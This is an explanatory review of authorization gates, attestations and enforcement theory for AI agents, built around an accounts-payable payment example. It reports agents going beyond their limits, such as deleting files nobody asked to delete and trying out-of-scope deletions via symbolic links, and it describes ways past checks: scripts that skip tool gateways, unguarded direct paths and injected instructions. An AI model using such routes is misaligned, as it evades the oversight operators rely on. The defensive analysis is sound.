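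Gateways can also work at different levels. Many receive tool calls, so a script that the agent writes and runs may bypass them. Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, instead runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that leave it. The check therefore handles tool calls and scripts as the same kind of event. The drawback is that the operator can express fewer rules, because the check receives a file path or a web request where a tool gateway would receive a named payment tool with labelled fields. Hempel and colleagues regard the two levels as complementary.

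Kairos also makes one exception, for traffic to the company that provides the model. It logs this traffic but always releases it, because the agent needs the model to run. The check would apparently not cover the actions of any tools that the provider runs on its own servers.

When the check sits at the resource, a forgotten copy of a password is much less dangerous, because the password alone isn't enough to get in. Fatmi tested this with a program that stood in for the tool and refused any action without a signed permission for that exact action. It rejected 10,000 attempts to reach the tool through a different software kit and another 10,000 that reused an old permission for a new action. But Fatmi wrote both the check and the program that enforced it. An ordinary company would have to persuade its bank to require such permissions, which is one reason it matters who owns the enforcement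 point.

The bank can find out who owns the new account, but it also can't tell whether the supplier delivered the goods, so the company can't leave the whole decision to the bank. It would be sensible for the company's gateway to check the invoice against the order and the delivery, and for the bank to refuse any payment that arrives without the gateway's signed approval.

### Complete mediation depends on the installation

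A vendor can prove that its check never releases a payment without a valid single-use grant, but this doesn't prove that every payment needs a grant. Wu and colleagues separate the two claims because the first is about a design and the second is about one company's installation of it. To establish the second, somebody has to examine the systems the company runs.

In a demonstration in *CONTINUITY*, the software leaves one direct path to the protected effect open, and the effect goes through even though every permit and receipt on the normal path still works correctly. *ZeroGate* lists places where companies might find such paths, including retries, alternative credentials, direct calls through a supplier's software kit, commands typed into a shell and background jobs. Khan's remedy for the framework problem, an external gate called SoundGate, blocked every violation the tests had measured,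 but Khan states that this holds only if every action with an outside effect goes through the gate.

Even a system's designer can miscount the paths that pass through a check. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a check built into an operating system's kernel, the core software through which programs reach files and devices. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths passed through the check. In July 2026 the author rebuilt the test, found that only 43 of 59 paths did, and withdrew the original claim. This was one person's system, on one machine, with a test designed for the purpose. The count will be harder for a company with twenty years of accumulated finance software.

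Wu and colleagues want anyone who claims complete mediation to state which effects the check protects, which components can produce them and which alternative routes the operator has closed. *Metis* (2026) makes a similar demand of the gate itself, because an agent can often reach the same result through tools with different checks. At the accounts-payable company, money can leave through the agent's payment tool, but also through the bank's website, the batch script, the payroll system, direct debits and company cards.

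The company would miss most of these if it started from the agent's list of tools. It would do better to ask the bank for every user, key and mandate it accepts, then cancel or restrict those that don't require a grant. It would have to repeat this whenever it connected a new system. Trying to break in also helps, but Anderson warned that a failed attempt doesn't show that a system is secure, since the testers may have missed the flaw.

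Hempel and colleagues cite the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as evidence that agents can compromise infrastructure far beyond their task. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will use only the routes described in its documentation.

Companies often introduce a check in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have decided but stops nothing. Shadow mode is good for finding missing connections and rules that would block legitimate work, but it can't show that the check prevents anything. *ZeroGate* advises testing the layout of the whole installation before enforcement begins, because turning on the refusals does not close routes that bypass the check. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, claims that most companies have reached only the shadow-mode stage, since they can log what their AI systems did but can't interrupt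 what they are about to do, though it cites no survey to support this.

### When the check is down

Every check will sometimes be unavailable, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the system will then block actions (fail closed) or let them proceed (*fail open*). B. counts an arrangement as failing open if it records decisions but lets the action go ahead when nobody can reach the authority that makes them. To fail closed, the system must treat a timeout, missing evidence or an invalid reply as a refusal. A programmer can easily get this wrong by treating an error message from the check as a lack of objections. Fatmi's prototype denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests that simulated a timeout or an emergency stop.

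Suppose the company makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day and the check is down for two hours, so about 100 requests arrive during the outage. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and each fraud costs 48,000 euros, failing open has an expected cost of 4,800 euros. Failing closed makes 100 suppliers wait up to two hours, which costs almost nothing. The expected cost of failing open is even higher if a fraudster can overload the check or learn that it is down, because the fraudulent requests will then arrive during the outage.

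If the check fails closed, anyone who can knock it out can stop all the company's payments, and a three-day outage at the end of the month would leave staff unpaid. Blocking some actions can also be dangerous. An agent that cancels stolen passwords or shuts a valve when pressure rises should probably be able to do so even if the check is unreachable, so the operator has to decide for each type of action whether to block or allow it during an outage. The operator might also give two senior employees a way to release urgent payments by hand, as long as the agent can't use that route. ISACA's article warns that a check becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined how it behaves in an outage.

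An experiment by Hempel and colleagues suggests how an outage would affect the agent's work, although they did not simulate one. Kairos normally sends unclear cases to a judge, which in the experiments was a separate language model. It treats a failed call or an unreadable reply as a refusal. The researchers also tested a strict version that refused every unclear case, as would happen if the judge were permanently down. Without any attacks, the agent completed 42.7 per cent of its tasks under the strict version, compared with 85.1 per cent when the judge was available. The strict version stopped attacks about as well as the normal one.

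When the judge was available in these attack-free runs, the written rules alone released 83 per cent of the agent's actions, so only about a sixth reached the judge. Losing the judge still halved the number of completed tasks, presumably because a task takes several steps and one refusal can make the whole task fail. A company that estimates the effect of an outage from the share of individual requests that would be refused may therefore greatly underestimate it.

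### Holding an action until more evidence arrives

A check that can only allow or refuse has to decide when the request arrives, although the best evidence may come later. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outsider's guide while setting up a software project. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a small script that runs automatically whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue on a private copy. When the agent records a new version, the hook runs and tries to send a secret key to an outside address. The written rules stop that request, and the judge discards the change because there is now evidence of what the hook does.

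How Kairos holds an action depends on what the action affects:

- It *stages* a change to a file by making the change in a copy that only the agent can use, and later merges the copy or throws it away.
- It *stalls* an outgoing request if the agent needs no more than a report of success. The request waits at the boundary, and the agent carries on with a stand-in reply.
- It *blocks* on a request whose real answer the agent needs, such as one that fetches a web page. The agent has to wait, because the system must decide before sending anything.

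Kairos could stall a payment of 48,000 euros in this way. The agent would receive a stand-in reply saying that the money had been sent, and would mark the invoice as paid in a staged copy of the ledger. If the supplier's bank then reported that someone else owned the account, the company could discard both the payment and the ledger entry. Kairos would have to decide whether to release the payment before the agent could email the supplier to say that the money was on its way, because the email would let the stand-in reply affect the outside world.

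Holding works less well when later steps depend on the action. Kairos can discard the agent's files but can't erase the false report of success from the agent's working context, so it has to send a notice that the action never took place. In a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1 per cent with Kairos, against a reported 55.5 per cent without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usual success rate, but those with two or more kept only 62 per cent. Some actions also lose their value while they are held, such as an order to buy shares at today's price.

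On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection. On a related benchmark in which the attacker rewrote the instructions over six rounds, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, as a user might with an invoice, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

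These figures come from one run of each configuration. They test the rules and the judge but not the boundary, because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program and the agent had no virtual machine to escape from. The researchers used an adapter to turn each simulated call into an event for Kairos. The claim that no action can avoid the check rests on the design and on several assumptions, including that the agent cannot break out of the virtual machine, that the host computer is trustworthy, and that the agent has no other channel to the outside.

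### Permitted deletions that nobody wanted

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested what a check can establish when everything does pass through it. The study, first posted in August 2026, concerns agents that manage files and keep a memory an attacker can write to. In October, Leong added a test of two external checks. One admits a memory record only if it carries a valid cryptographic tag, and the other allows a deletion only if the software running the agent holds a token for the affected folder. The model never handles the token. Leong ran 1,350 trials with three commercial models and compared the files on a real directory tree before and after each trial.

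In 750 of the trials, the record was forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned, and the check rejected all 750 records before any model read them. No file outside the permitted scope disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. That total somewhat overstates the check's success, because only 300 trials involved a token. A more useful figure is the 83 attempts the models made to delete something outside the token's folder, all of which the check refused.

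Of those attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, an entry that appears in one folder but leads to another. A simpler check that compared only the text of the file path would have allowed all 34. Both checks enforce the same written rule, that the agent may delete files only in the temporary folder, but the simpler one doesn't look up where the path leads. An operator who read only the rule would not know which check was installed.

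Leong calls this a functional test, not an estimate of how well the checks would resist a determined attacker, because the checks are fixed procedures that should give these results if the code is correct. At one point the code had a fault that let a record dated ten minutes in the future pass the freshness test, because its calculated age was negative. In three calls, a model named a code-execution tool that the check did not cover, and the calls had no effect only because the test environment had no such tool. Leong has released no data with the paper and says no human has independently replicated the work.

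The result was very different in another 42 trials, where a tool produced a record with a valid tag and a request to delete files inside the permitted folder, and the software held a valid token for that folder. The agent deleted files in 31 of these trials, although nobody with the authority to order the deletion had asked for it. The tag correctly showed that the record came from the tool, and the token correctly showed that the agent could delete files in that folder, but neither showed whether the tool was entitled to order the deletion. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone else tricks it into using its real authority.

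The check enforced limits on which files the agent could delete, but it could not enforce the purpose of the permission. Refusing all deletions would have prevented the harm but also blocked the agent's ordinary work. In a separate set of 150 trials with legitimate deletion requests, the agent carried out at least one permitted deletion in 120, and in 144 when Leong allowed the models longer outputs.

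The accounts-payable company would have the same problem if it let its agent pay any approved supplier up to 50,000 euros. If someone submitted a false invoice within that limit in an approved supplier's name, the check would work as designed and still release the money. A narrower permission would reduce this risk. For example, the company could authorize each payment separately, and only after the warehouse has confirmed the delivery.

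## From a proposed action to a single-use permission

To authorise each payment separately, the company needs a procedure that ties every permission to a particular invoice, amount and account, and to evidence that the agent did not produce. Several designs from 2026 use roughly the same procedure. The table applies it to the accounts-payable agent's payment of 48,000 euros.

| Step | What happens to the payment | Error it prevents |
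|---|---|---|
| Declared intent | The agent states that it wants to pay this invoice | Using evidence collected for no particular act to justify any act |
| Exact final form | The amount, currency and account are fixed | Approving a plan and then executing a different payment |
| Required evidence | Three parties other than the agent attest the facts | Relying on the agent's own account of the facts |
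| Verification | The decision point checks each attestation | Accepting forged, borrowed, stale or missing evidence |
| Decision | A fixed rule permits or refuses the payment | Deciding differently on the same facts |
| Grant | The agent receives a permission for this payment only | Leaving the agent with a standing power to pay |
| Single use | The permission lapses once someone has used it | Paying twice on one approval |
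| Record | The evidence and decision enter a log | Changing the history later without anyone noticing |

Salfeld-Nebgen's model explains the evidence most clearly. Wu and colleagues focus more on the action's exact form and on what can go wrong after the decision.

### Evidence the agent can carry but not forge

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent is a courier and cannot make payments itself. It asks a central service, the hub, for permission to pay the invoice. The hub replies with a random identifier for the request and a list of the attestations required. The agent collects a signed statement from each attester and takes them to the hub, which decides whether to allow the payment and refuses by default.

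The company might require three attesters for this payment. The purchasing system attests how much of the order is still unpaid, and the warehouse attests that the goods have arrived. An employee who manages supplier records calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the message about the new bank came in, then attests which account the supplier confirmed. The agent should start with the call, because the other two attestations could expire while the employee waits for an answer.

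Each attester signs with a private key. The hub has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. The employee's attestation, adapted from the format in Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, might look like this:

```
{
  "source_id":  "supplier_records",
  "intent_id":  "int-4c81",
  "expires_at": "14:06",
  "payload":    { "confirmed_account": "account ending 3391" },
  "signature":  "(covers the four fields above)"
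}
```

If the agent changes the account, the identifier or the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. The hub makes four checks before it applies any rule:

- **Signature.** The hub verifies each signature with the public key it has on file for that attester. This stops the agent from inventing an attestation or altering a real one.
- **Intent.** The identifier in each attestation must be the one the hub issued for this payment, so the agent can't reuse evidence from another.
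- **Expiry.** The hub rejects an attestation that arrives after its expiry time, even if it was true when the attester signed it.
- **Completeness.** All three attestations must be present. Otherwise the agent could leave out the one that would have caused a refusal.

The hub then combines the attested facts and applies the rule. In Cedar, the policy language that Salfeld-Nebgen uses, the rule could be:

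```
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when {
  context.unpaid_on_order   >= resource.amount &&
  context.goods_received    == true &&
  context.confirmed_account == resource.account
};
```

Here `resource` is the payment as the hub recorded it when the agent declared its intent, and `context` contains only facts from attestations that passed the four checks. If any of the three conditions fails, the hub refuses the payment.

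### One payment that passes and one that fails

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks. The hub issues the identifier int-4c81, the employee reaches the supplier, and by 14:02 the agent has three attestations that are valid until at least 14:05. According to them, 48,000 euros of the order is unpaid, the goods have arrived, and the supplier uses the account ending in 3391. The four checks succeed and the rule permits the payment, so the hub can either pay the supplier itself or give the agent a signed token that is valid only for this payment.

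Now suppose the goods are still on a lorry, so the warehouse won't attest their arrival. A few minutes earlier, the agent paid the same supplier 12,000 euros for a smaller order, under the identifier int-4c7e. It still has the warehouse's attestation for that order and submits it with the other two attesters' new ones. The signature is genuine, the attestation has not expired, and the hub has a statement from all three attesters. But the hub rejects the request because the warehouse's attestation is for int-4c7e and the request is for int-4c81. Without this comparison, the hub would have found `goods_received` true and paid 48,000 euros for goods that hadn't arrived. The agent can't change the identifier in the attestation, because the warehouse's signature covers it.

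The company would need to close a gap in this protection. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the testing service attests that the tests passed, but its payload does not include the version of the software it tested. If the warehouse used the same format, the agent could give it the right identifier but ask about the wrong order. The warehouse would then sign a true statement about the smaller delivery, and the hub would accept it as evidence for the larger payment. To prevent this, the hub can store the exact payment under its identifier and have each attester look it up there, so the agent cannot choose what the attester is asked. The rule above assumes the company has done this.

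### The gap between check and use

Even when every attestation is about the right payment, the record behind one can change before the money moves. Suppose the warehouse attests at 14:01 that the goods have arrived. At 14:03 a clerk opens the crates, finds them empty and corrects the record. The hub still releases the payment at 14:04 because the attestation is valid until 14:06. Each check worked as designed, but the record changed between the *time of check* and the *time of use*.

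Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that in 56 of them a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which could have changed in between. The figure counts opportunities for an error or attack and doesn't measure how often either would happen in practice.

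Lilienthal and Hong also tried to reduce the problem. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53. Joining two tool calls into one operation worked much better because the agent no longer stopped to think between them. In one of the benchmark's environments, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. They describe the joined calls as atomic, meaning indivisible, but something could still change in 0.07 seconds.

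Salfeld-Nebgen relies mainly on expiry, which limits how old a fact can be. If the warehouse corrects one record in 1,000 during each eight-hour day, at random times, an attestation that is a full working day old would be wrong about once in 1,000 payments, and one five minutes old about once in 96,000. The shorter limit greatly reduces errors from ordinary mistakes, but it helps less against a fraudster who can choose when to act and needs only a minute or two. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that expiry limits the risk without removing it, and suggests a short validity period or a fresh check just before execution for facts that can change abruptly.

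A permission can also become outdated before it expires. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, describe a coding agent with several sessions. One session asked to write to a file. While that write was pending, another session received approval and changed the same file. Nobody had revoked the first session's approval, so the software carried out its write and overwrote the newer version. Zhang and colleagues observed this in one live run. In separate controlled tests, they made the software compare the file's current version with the approved version just before writing, and it blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

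The company could do the same by putting the version number of the supplier's record in the grant and refusing payment if anyone has edited the record since. Checking the version number is safer than comparing account numbers, because someone might change the account and then change it back.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the idea to computing infrastructure. A signed certificate may approve a change to a server, but another process may alter the security rules or shut the server down before the change runs. The broker compares the live state with the approved one and checks for revocation before executing the change. The paper claims that this closes the gap between approval and execution, but it does so only if nothing can change between the broker's last comparison and the action.

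The gap closes completely only if one system controls both the fact and the effect. *Programmable logic controllers*, the small computers that run factory machines, routinely test a command against state they own in the same cycle that executes it, according to *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). A bank can likewise check an account's balance and debit the account in a single transaction. But the bank doesn't control the warehouse's records, so the company would have to lock the delivery record until the bank confirmed the transfer. This might be worthwhile for a very large payment, but for most payments the company will probably accept a gap of a few minutes.

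### A root policy that local rules cannot weaken

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub applies one rule, but a large company usually has several layers of rules, and a local office may want to relax one that slows it down. Wu and colleagues deal with this in EBL-Core, which specifies what a check must do between receiving a final request and releasing the power to carry it out.

EBL-Core has a *root policy* and an *operational policy*, and an action needs permission from both. Each can also demand evidence. The operational policy can add restrictions and demand more evidence, but it can't remove or reinterpret anything in the root policy. If K is the root policy and P the operational policy, then for the same intent, evidence, context and time,

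Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅).

Every action allowed under both policies is also allowed under the root policy alone. This is because an action must meet every condition, so adding a condition can't allow any new actions.

In the accounts-payable example, head office could use the root policy to require a telephone call confirming new bank details. A local office could add a second signature above 20,000 euros, but it couldn't drop the call, even during a busy December. This protection depends on head office's control over the root policy, because anyone who can replace that policy can remove the call. Wu and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

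EBL-Core also refuses an action if any required evidence is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence. If the warehouse attests that the goods arrived but an accepted delivery company attests that they are still in transit, the payment waits until someone resolves the conflict.

Before the decision, every field in the request that affects the payment must have one definite value. The software computes a short digital fingerprint from those values. In Wu and colleagues' example, an instruction allows a transfer of up to 10,000 units of a digital currency to one recipient, Alice, and the agent's final request is for 7,500. Changing the recipient to Bob changes the fingerprint, so the existing approval no longer applies.

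This matters even if nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Zhang and colleagues studied a server that reuses parts of a model's computation for different customers. When they interrupted the loading of that stored computation, in all 10 runs the model wrote a tool call in the second customer's session that named the first customer. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. The second customer had logged in correctly and the call fitted its schema, so a check on the form of the request would have found nothing wrong. EBL-Core would refuse such a call if the customer's original instruction named the right target.

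### Deciding, granting and redeeming

EBL-Core separates the decision from the power to act on it. A positive decision first produces what Wu and colleagues call an *execution release contract*, a record of the exact request, policies, evidence and result. An auditor can hold this record without being able to spend any money. A separate component verifies the record and issues the grant. Someone then *redeems* the grant by using it to carry out the payment.

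Keeping these steps separate prevents some easy mistakes that arise when a system has only one object called an approval. For instance, a refusal also produces a signed record, and a carelessly written program might accept any record with a valid signature. In EBL-Core, a refusal can't produce a grant. The payment system also can't treat an old decision as permission to pay today, because redemption rechecks the conditions.

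A grant starts as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked. It can never return to issued. When someone redeems it, the system must check the conditions, mark the grant as consumed and carry out the protected action as one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues rule out a second check followed by a separate action, because something could change in between.

A unique number on each grant is not enough to prevent double payment. If two gateways receive the same grant at the same moment, each may find that the number hasn't been used before and pay. They need a shared register that lets only one of them mark the grant as consumed. The register still can't stop the agent from requesting a second grant to pay the same invoice again, so the rule above also checks the order's unpaid balance in the purchasing system. That system has to subtract each payment promptly, or two grants could rely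 on the same unpaid 48,000 euros.

In the basic version of EBL-Core, a grant can't be redeemed if the policies, evidence or recorded context have changed since the decision, even if the change would make no difference to the result. The context in the worked example includes the account's balance. A company that makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day makes one every 72 seconds on average. If they all come from one account, a grant that waits five minutes will lapse because about four other payments have changed the balance. To avoid this, the company could use each grant within seconds of issuing it, or leave the balance out of the context and let the bank check it.

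### What the EBL-Core tests show

Wu and colleagues' reference software passed 34 static cases, which varied the request, the instruction, the policies and the evidence. A further 15 checks included an attempt to use an expired grant. The researchers also sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to revoke a grant at the same time as a request to redeem it, and no grant took effect after its revocation.

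These results are good evidence that the program follows its specification. But the test kept the grants in a single program's memory, used a lock to process requests one at a time, and only simulated the transfer. A real bank's systems are separate from the company's, so the connection could fail after the bank has paid but before the company has marked the grant as consumed. If the company's software then tries again, the bank could pay the supplier twice unless it recognises the grant's number and refuses the second request.

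Wu and colleagues also state that their tests don't establish that the evidence is true or that the payment has the intended result. They wrote a separate verifier to repeat each decision, but it shares some basic code with the program it checks, so they don't call the two independent. The verifier still helped during development, when the two programs disagreed about whether an empty recipient field made a request malformed or merely inconsistent with the instruction, and the researchers had to settle the point.

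### What the record can prove

Someone may later need to establish why the company made the payment. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub adds the signed attestations, the decision and the receipt to a *tamper-evident log*. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the earlier entries, so altering an old entry breaks the match with every later one. An outside auditor can check the attesters' signatures and reapply the rule to see whether it gives the same decision.

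The log makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. If the company controls the only copy, it could alter an entry and recompute the fingerprints that follow. It should therefore regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as its auditor, who could then notice if the log had been rewritten.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence of who an agent is, evidence that it had permission and evidence of what it did. A valid grant in the log shows that the company permitted the payment, but a bank statement or similar record is needed to show that the money moved.

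*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* proposes a certificate that stays with an action from the request to the outcome, whichever agent software the company uses. Despite the name, the certificate is a package of records, not a mathematical proof. It covers five checkpoints: whether the action is admissible, the opening of a record, the assumptions behind the action, any approval, and the result. It also states how far an approval could be enforced, since some agent software can wait for a person before acting, while other software reports the action only afterwards. An auditor should be able to see, for example, if the finance officer's approval arrived after the money had left.

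In a benchmark of 96 runs built from 24 scenarios, the certificate system chose the expected response every time, compared with 58 per cent for static rules. This result is hard to assess because the paper withholds the scenarios and the exact thresholds. Only about 52 per cent of the expected receipts were present, which is a more informative figure. The paper attributes the missing receipts to including agent software that can't be stopped before it acts.

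*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that checks a run afterwards. The system signs each event and links it to the previous one. A validator then checks that every recorded action had permission, that refused actions had no effect, and that nobody has altered the record. It issues a certificate only if every check passes, and the company can require that certificate before the agent starts its next task. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which would be unnoticeable in a payment.

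Rhodes and Kang, who work at AlphaBitCore, introduced thousands of altered records and bypasses, and the prototype also rejected all of them. They say this result follows from how they built the prototype, and that it confirms the mechanism works but not that it is secure. A payment that never enters the record is a harder problem, because the validator has nothing to examine. Their design therefore gives payment credentials to only one component, which must wait for the recorder's confirmation before it pays. If those credentials leak, a run that included a secret payment may still have a valid certificate.

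The certificate in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* can support a decision before payment, unlike one issued after the run, but only if the company's software can pause the agent at that point.

### True signatures and mistaken intentions

A signature identifies who made a statement, but the statement may be false. A warehouse worker may sign for crates without opening them. A fraudster may have taken over the supplier's telephone line and confirmed the new account. In both cases, the attestation passes all four checks and the rule permits the payment. Requiring more attestations helps only if the same error or deception wouldn't also mislead the other attesters. Stealing an attester's private key is even more effective, since the thief can then sign whatever the rule requires.

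All the attestations can also be true of a payment that nobody wanted. Suppose a manager tells the agent to pay everything the company owes the supplier by Friday, except invoices in dispute. The agent overlooks an email complaining about the quality of the goods and declares that it will pay the disputed 48,000 euros. The order is unpaid, the goods have arrived and the account is correct, so the hub allows it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model the agent writes the declaration itself, so a payment that matches the declaration shows only that the agent did what it said it would do.

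EBL-Core is stronger here because a trusted source other than the agent has to translate the manager's request into a structured instruction, and the agent can't go beyond it. But Wu and colleagues' specification doesn't cover that translation. Their check can detect that someone replaced the recipient later, but not that the translation named the wrong recipient. If the company uses a second language model for the translation, that model may overlook the same email.

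The company could show the manager the structured instruction, with the supplier, invoice numbers and maximum amounts, and ask for confirmation before the agent starts. This would catch the error if the manager recognised the number of the disputed invoice. That seems likely with three invoices on the list, but the manager may well approve a list of eighty without looking.

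## What a fixed rule can and cannot enforce

The rule for releasing the 48,000 euros concerns one payment and the evidence for it. Many rules a company wants concern several actions together, such as a limit on what an agent may spend in a day. Computer scientists have worked out which of these rules a check can enforce, provided that every action passes through it and it receives correct facts.

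### Safety properties and Schneider's result

A *trace* is the sequence of actions an agent takes. A policy divides all possible traces into those that comply and those that don't. Suppose the policy is that an agent may send nothing after its user revokes access. If the agent sends a message, loses access and then sends another, the second message violates the policy. The trace up to and including that message is a *bad prefix*, meaning that every possible continuation of it violates the policy. A policy is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.

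The term "safety property" has little to do with danger. A ban on file names in capital letters is a safety property, while a requirement that somebody eventually answer every alarm is not. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, gives "Every request is serviced" as an example similar to the alarm requirement. An agent that has ignored a request for a week hasn't yet broken this policy, because it could still answer tomorrow.

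The slides also list a policy that one value must not be correlated with another. Even a complete trace of one run can't show whether this policy was broken, because a correlation exists only across many runs. Discrimination by the bank's loan agent can't be detected from a single trace either, because the trace of one refusal doesn't include the other applications needed for a comparison.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. As *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises the setting, the monitor has no information about what the program will do next, and it must accept each action at once or abort the run. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it can abort a run without risking a mistake only when the actions so far guarantee a violation, however the run continues. Such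 a sequence of actions is called a bad prefix.

The monitor may base its decision on the whole history of the run. Basin and colleagues (2012) cite access rules that depend on earlier actions as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce. They refine the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of time, for example. A company could turn "pay every invoice eventually" into a safety property by adding a 30-day deadline, since an invoice still unpaid on day 31 makes a bad prefix. But a check can't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing or make the agent pay.

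### A theorem for actions that nobody can undo

*What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to the tool calls of AI agents. A gate decides on each call before it takes effect, and nobody can reverse the effect. The gate refuses a single action and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor aborts the whole run.

Ray requires the gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. A sound gate never releases a sequence of actions that forms a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. A transparent gate lets every action through unchanged if all the agent's proposals comply. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, because a gate that refuses everything is sound.

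The theorem applies to any policy that at least one trace satisfies. A deterministic gate can enforce such a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise the policy's *good prefixes*, the beginnings of traces that could still be completed in compliance. A gate that stores a single yes or no can enforce the ban on sending after revocation, but not a spending cap, which is also a safety property, because the gate can't add up the payments.

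One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether the history plus that action would still be a good prefix. If so, it releases the action. Otherwise, it refuses the action and leaves the history unchanged. The released actions therefore always form a good prefix, which makes the gate sound. A compliant trace has only good prefixes, so the gate never refuses an action in one, which makes it transparent.

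The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforced a policy that isn't a safety property. Some trace would then violate the policy without containing a bad prefix. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of that trace one by one. At each step, the actions proposed so far are also the beginning of some compliant trace. The gate has the same information in both cases, and transparency requires it to release the action in the compliant trace, so it must also release it in the violating one. It therefore releases the entire violating trace, so it can't be sound.

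Finally, the gate's memory can recognise the good prefixes. Anyone can run the gate over a finite sequence of actions and note whether it refuses any of them. The sequences that pass without a refusal are exactly the good prefixes.

Ray also proves that a gate cannot enforce more by deciding at random or by substituting a different action for the proposed one. Only the proof supports this theorem, because the paper's experiments concern fallible judges. The paper credits the classical theory to earlier authors and claims the adaptation to irreversible actions as its own.

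In this model, a refusal has no effect outside the agent. That describes most refused payments well, apart from late fees, but not emergency actions such as shutting a valve, where the refusal itself causes the damage.

### A confirmation that comes after the payment

A policy might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to release or refuse it immediately. Because a confirmation could still follow, which would make the payment compliant, a transparent gate has to release it. If the confirmation never comes, the policy is broken and the money is gone, but at no point could the gate have detected the violation.

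A more powerful kind of monitor can enforce the policy. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as end the run. Such a monitor can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both. The Kairos system similarly holds an agent's outgoing requests while it waits for evidence.

But holding back the payment works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment. An employee can confirm an order before the company pays, but a supplier can't confirm that it has received money the company hasn't sent, so the monitor would wait forever.

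The company can instead adopt a safety property that achieves most of what it wanted. For example, it could forbid a new payment to any supplier that hasn't yet confirmed the previous one. A gate can enforce this by remembering which suppliers have a confirmation outstanding, and the company then risks at most one unconfirmed payment per supplier. However, a supplier that is slow to answer emails will wait longer for its next payment.

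### A daily cap

Suppose the company lets its agent pay freelancers without separate approval, up to 10,000 euros a day for each recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. If *s* is the total already paid to this recipient today and *v* is the proposed payment, the gate releases the payment when

*s* + *v* ≤ 10,000.

The agent proposes four transfers to the same freelancer on the same day:

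| Proposed transfer | Already paid today | Total if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | Release |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | Release |
| 2,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | Release |

The transfer of 1,000 goes through because the gate counts only what it has released. If it also counted the refused 2,000, it would refuse the 1,000 too, and the freelancer would receive less than the policy allows.

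The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't control, or the agent could move the date forward whenever it reached the cap. Even with a reliable clock, the agent could pay 10,000 euros just before midnight and another 10,000 just after, because the cap applies to each calendar day. To prevent this, a company would need a limit over any 24-hour period, and the gate would have to record when it released each payment.

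### Harm built from permitted steps

Suppose a forged instruction tells the agent to move 40,000 euros, and the agent sends 8,000 to each of five freelancers' accounts, all controlled by the same fraudster. No recipient gets more than 10,000, so the gate releases everything. The gate has enforced the policy correctly, but the policy has no limit on the total.

The remedy is another counter that adds up payments to all recipients. With a daily limit of 20,000 euros, the first two transfers bring the total to 16,000 and the gate blocks the other three, so the company loses 16,000 euros instead of 40,000. The limit will also delay payments to honest freelancers on any day when the company owes them more than 20,000 euros in total, so the company has to take its usual daily payments into account when setting it.

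Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol applies the same idea to an agent's behaviour in general, giving each request a risk score that depends partly on the agent's recent actions. One test consisted of 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable on its own. An engine that used the same scoring but kept no history approved all 500. The protocol let the agent carry out two, started escalating requests after three actions and refused them after eleven.

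The comparison shows that the engine without a history needs memory, which no adjustment of its scores could replace. It provides much less evidence about whether the protocol can recognise harm. At these thresholds, the protocol would stop nearly all of the accounts-payable company's 400 daily payments if it counted them together.

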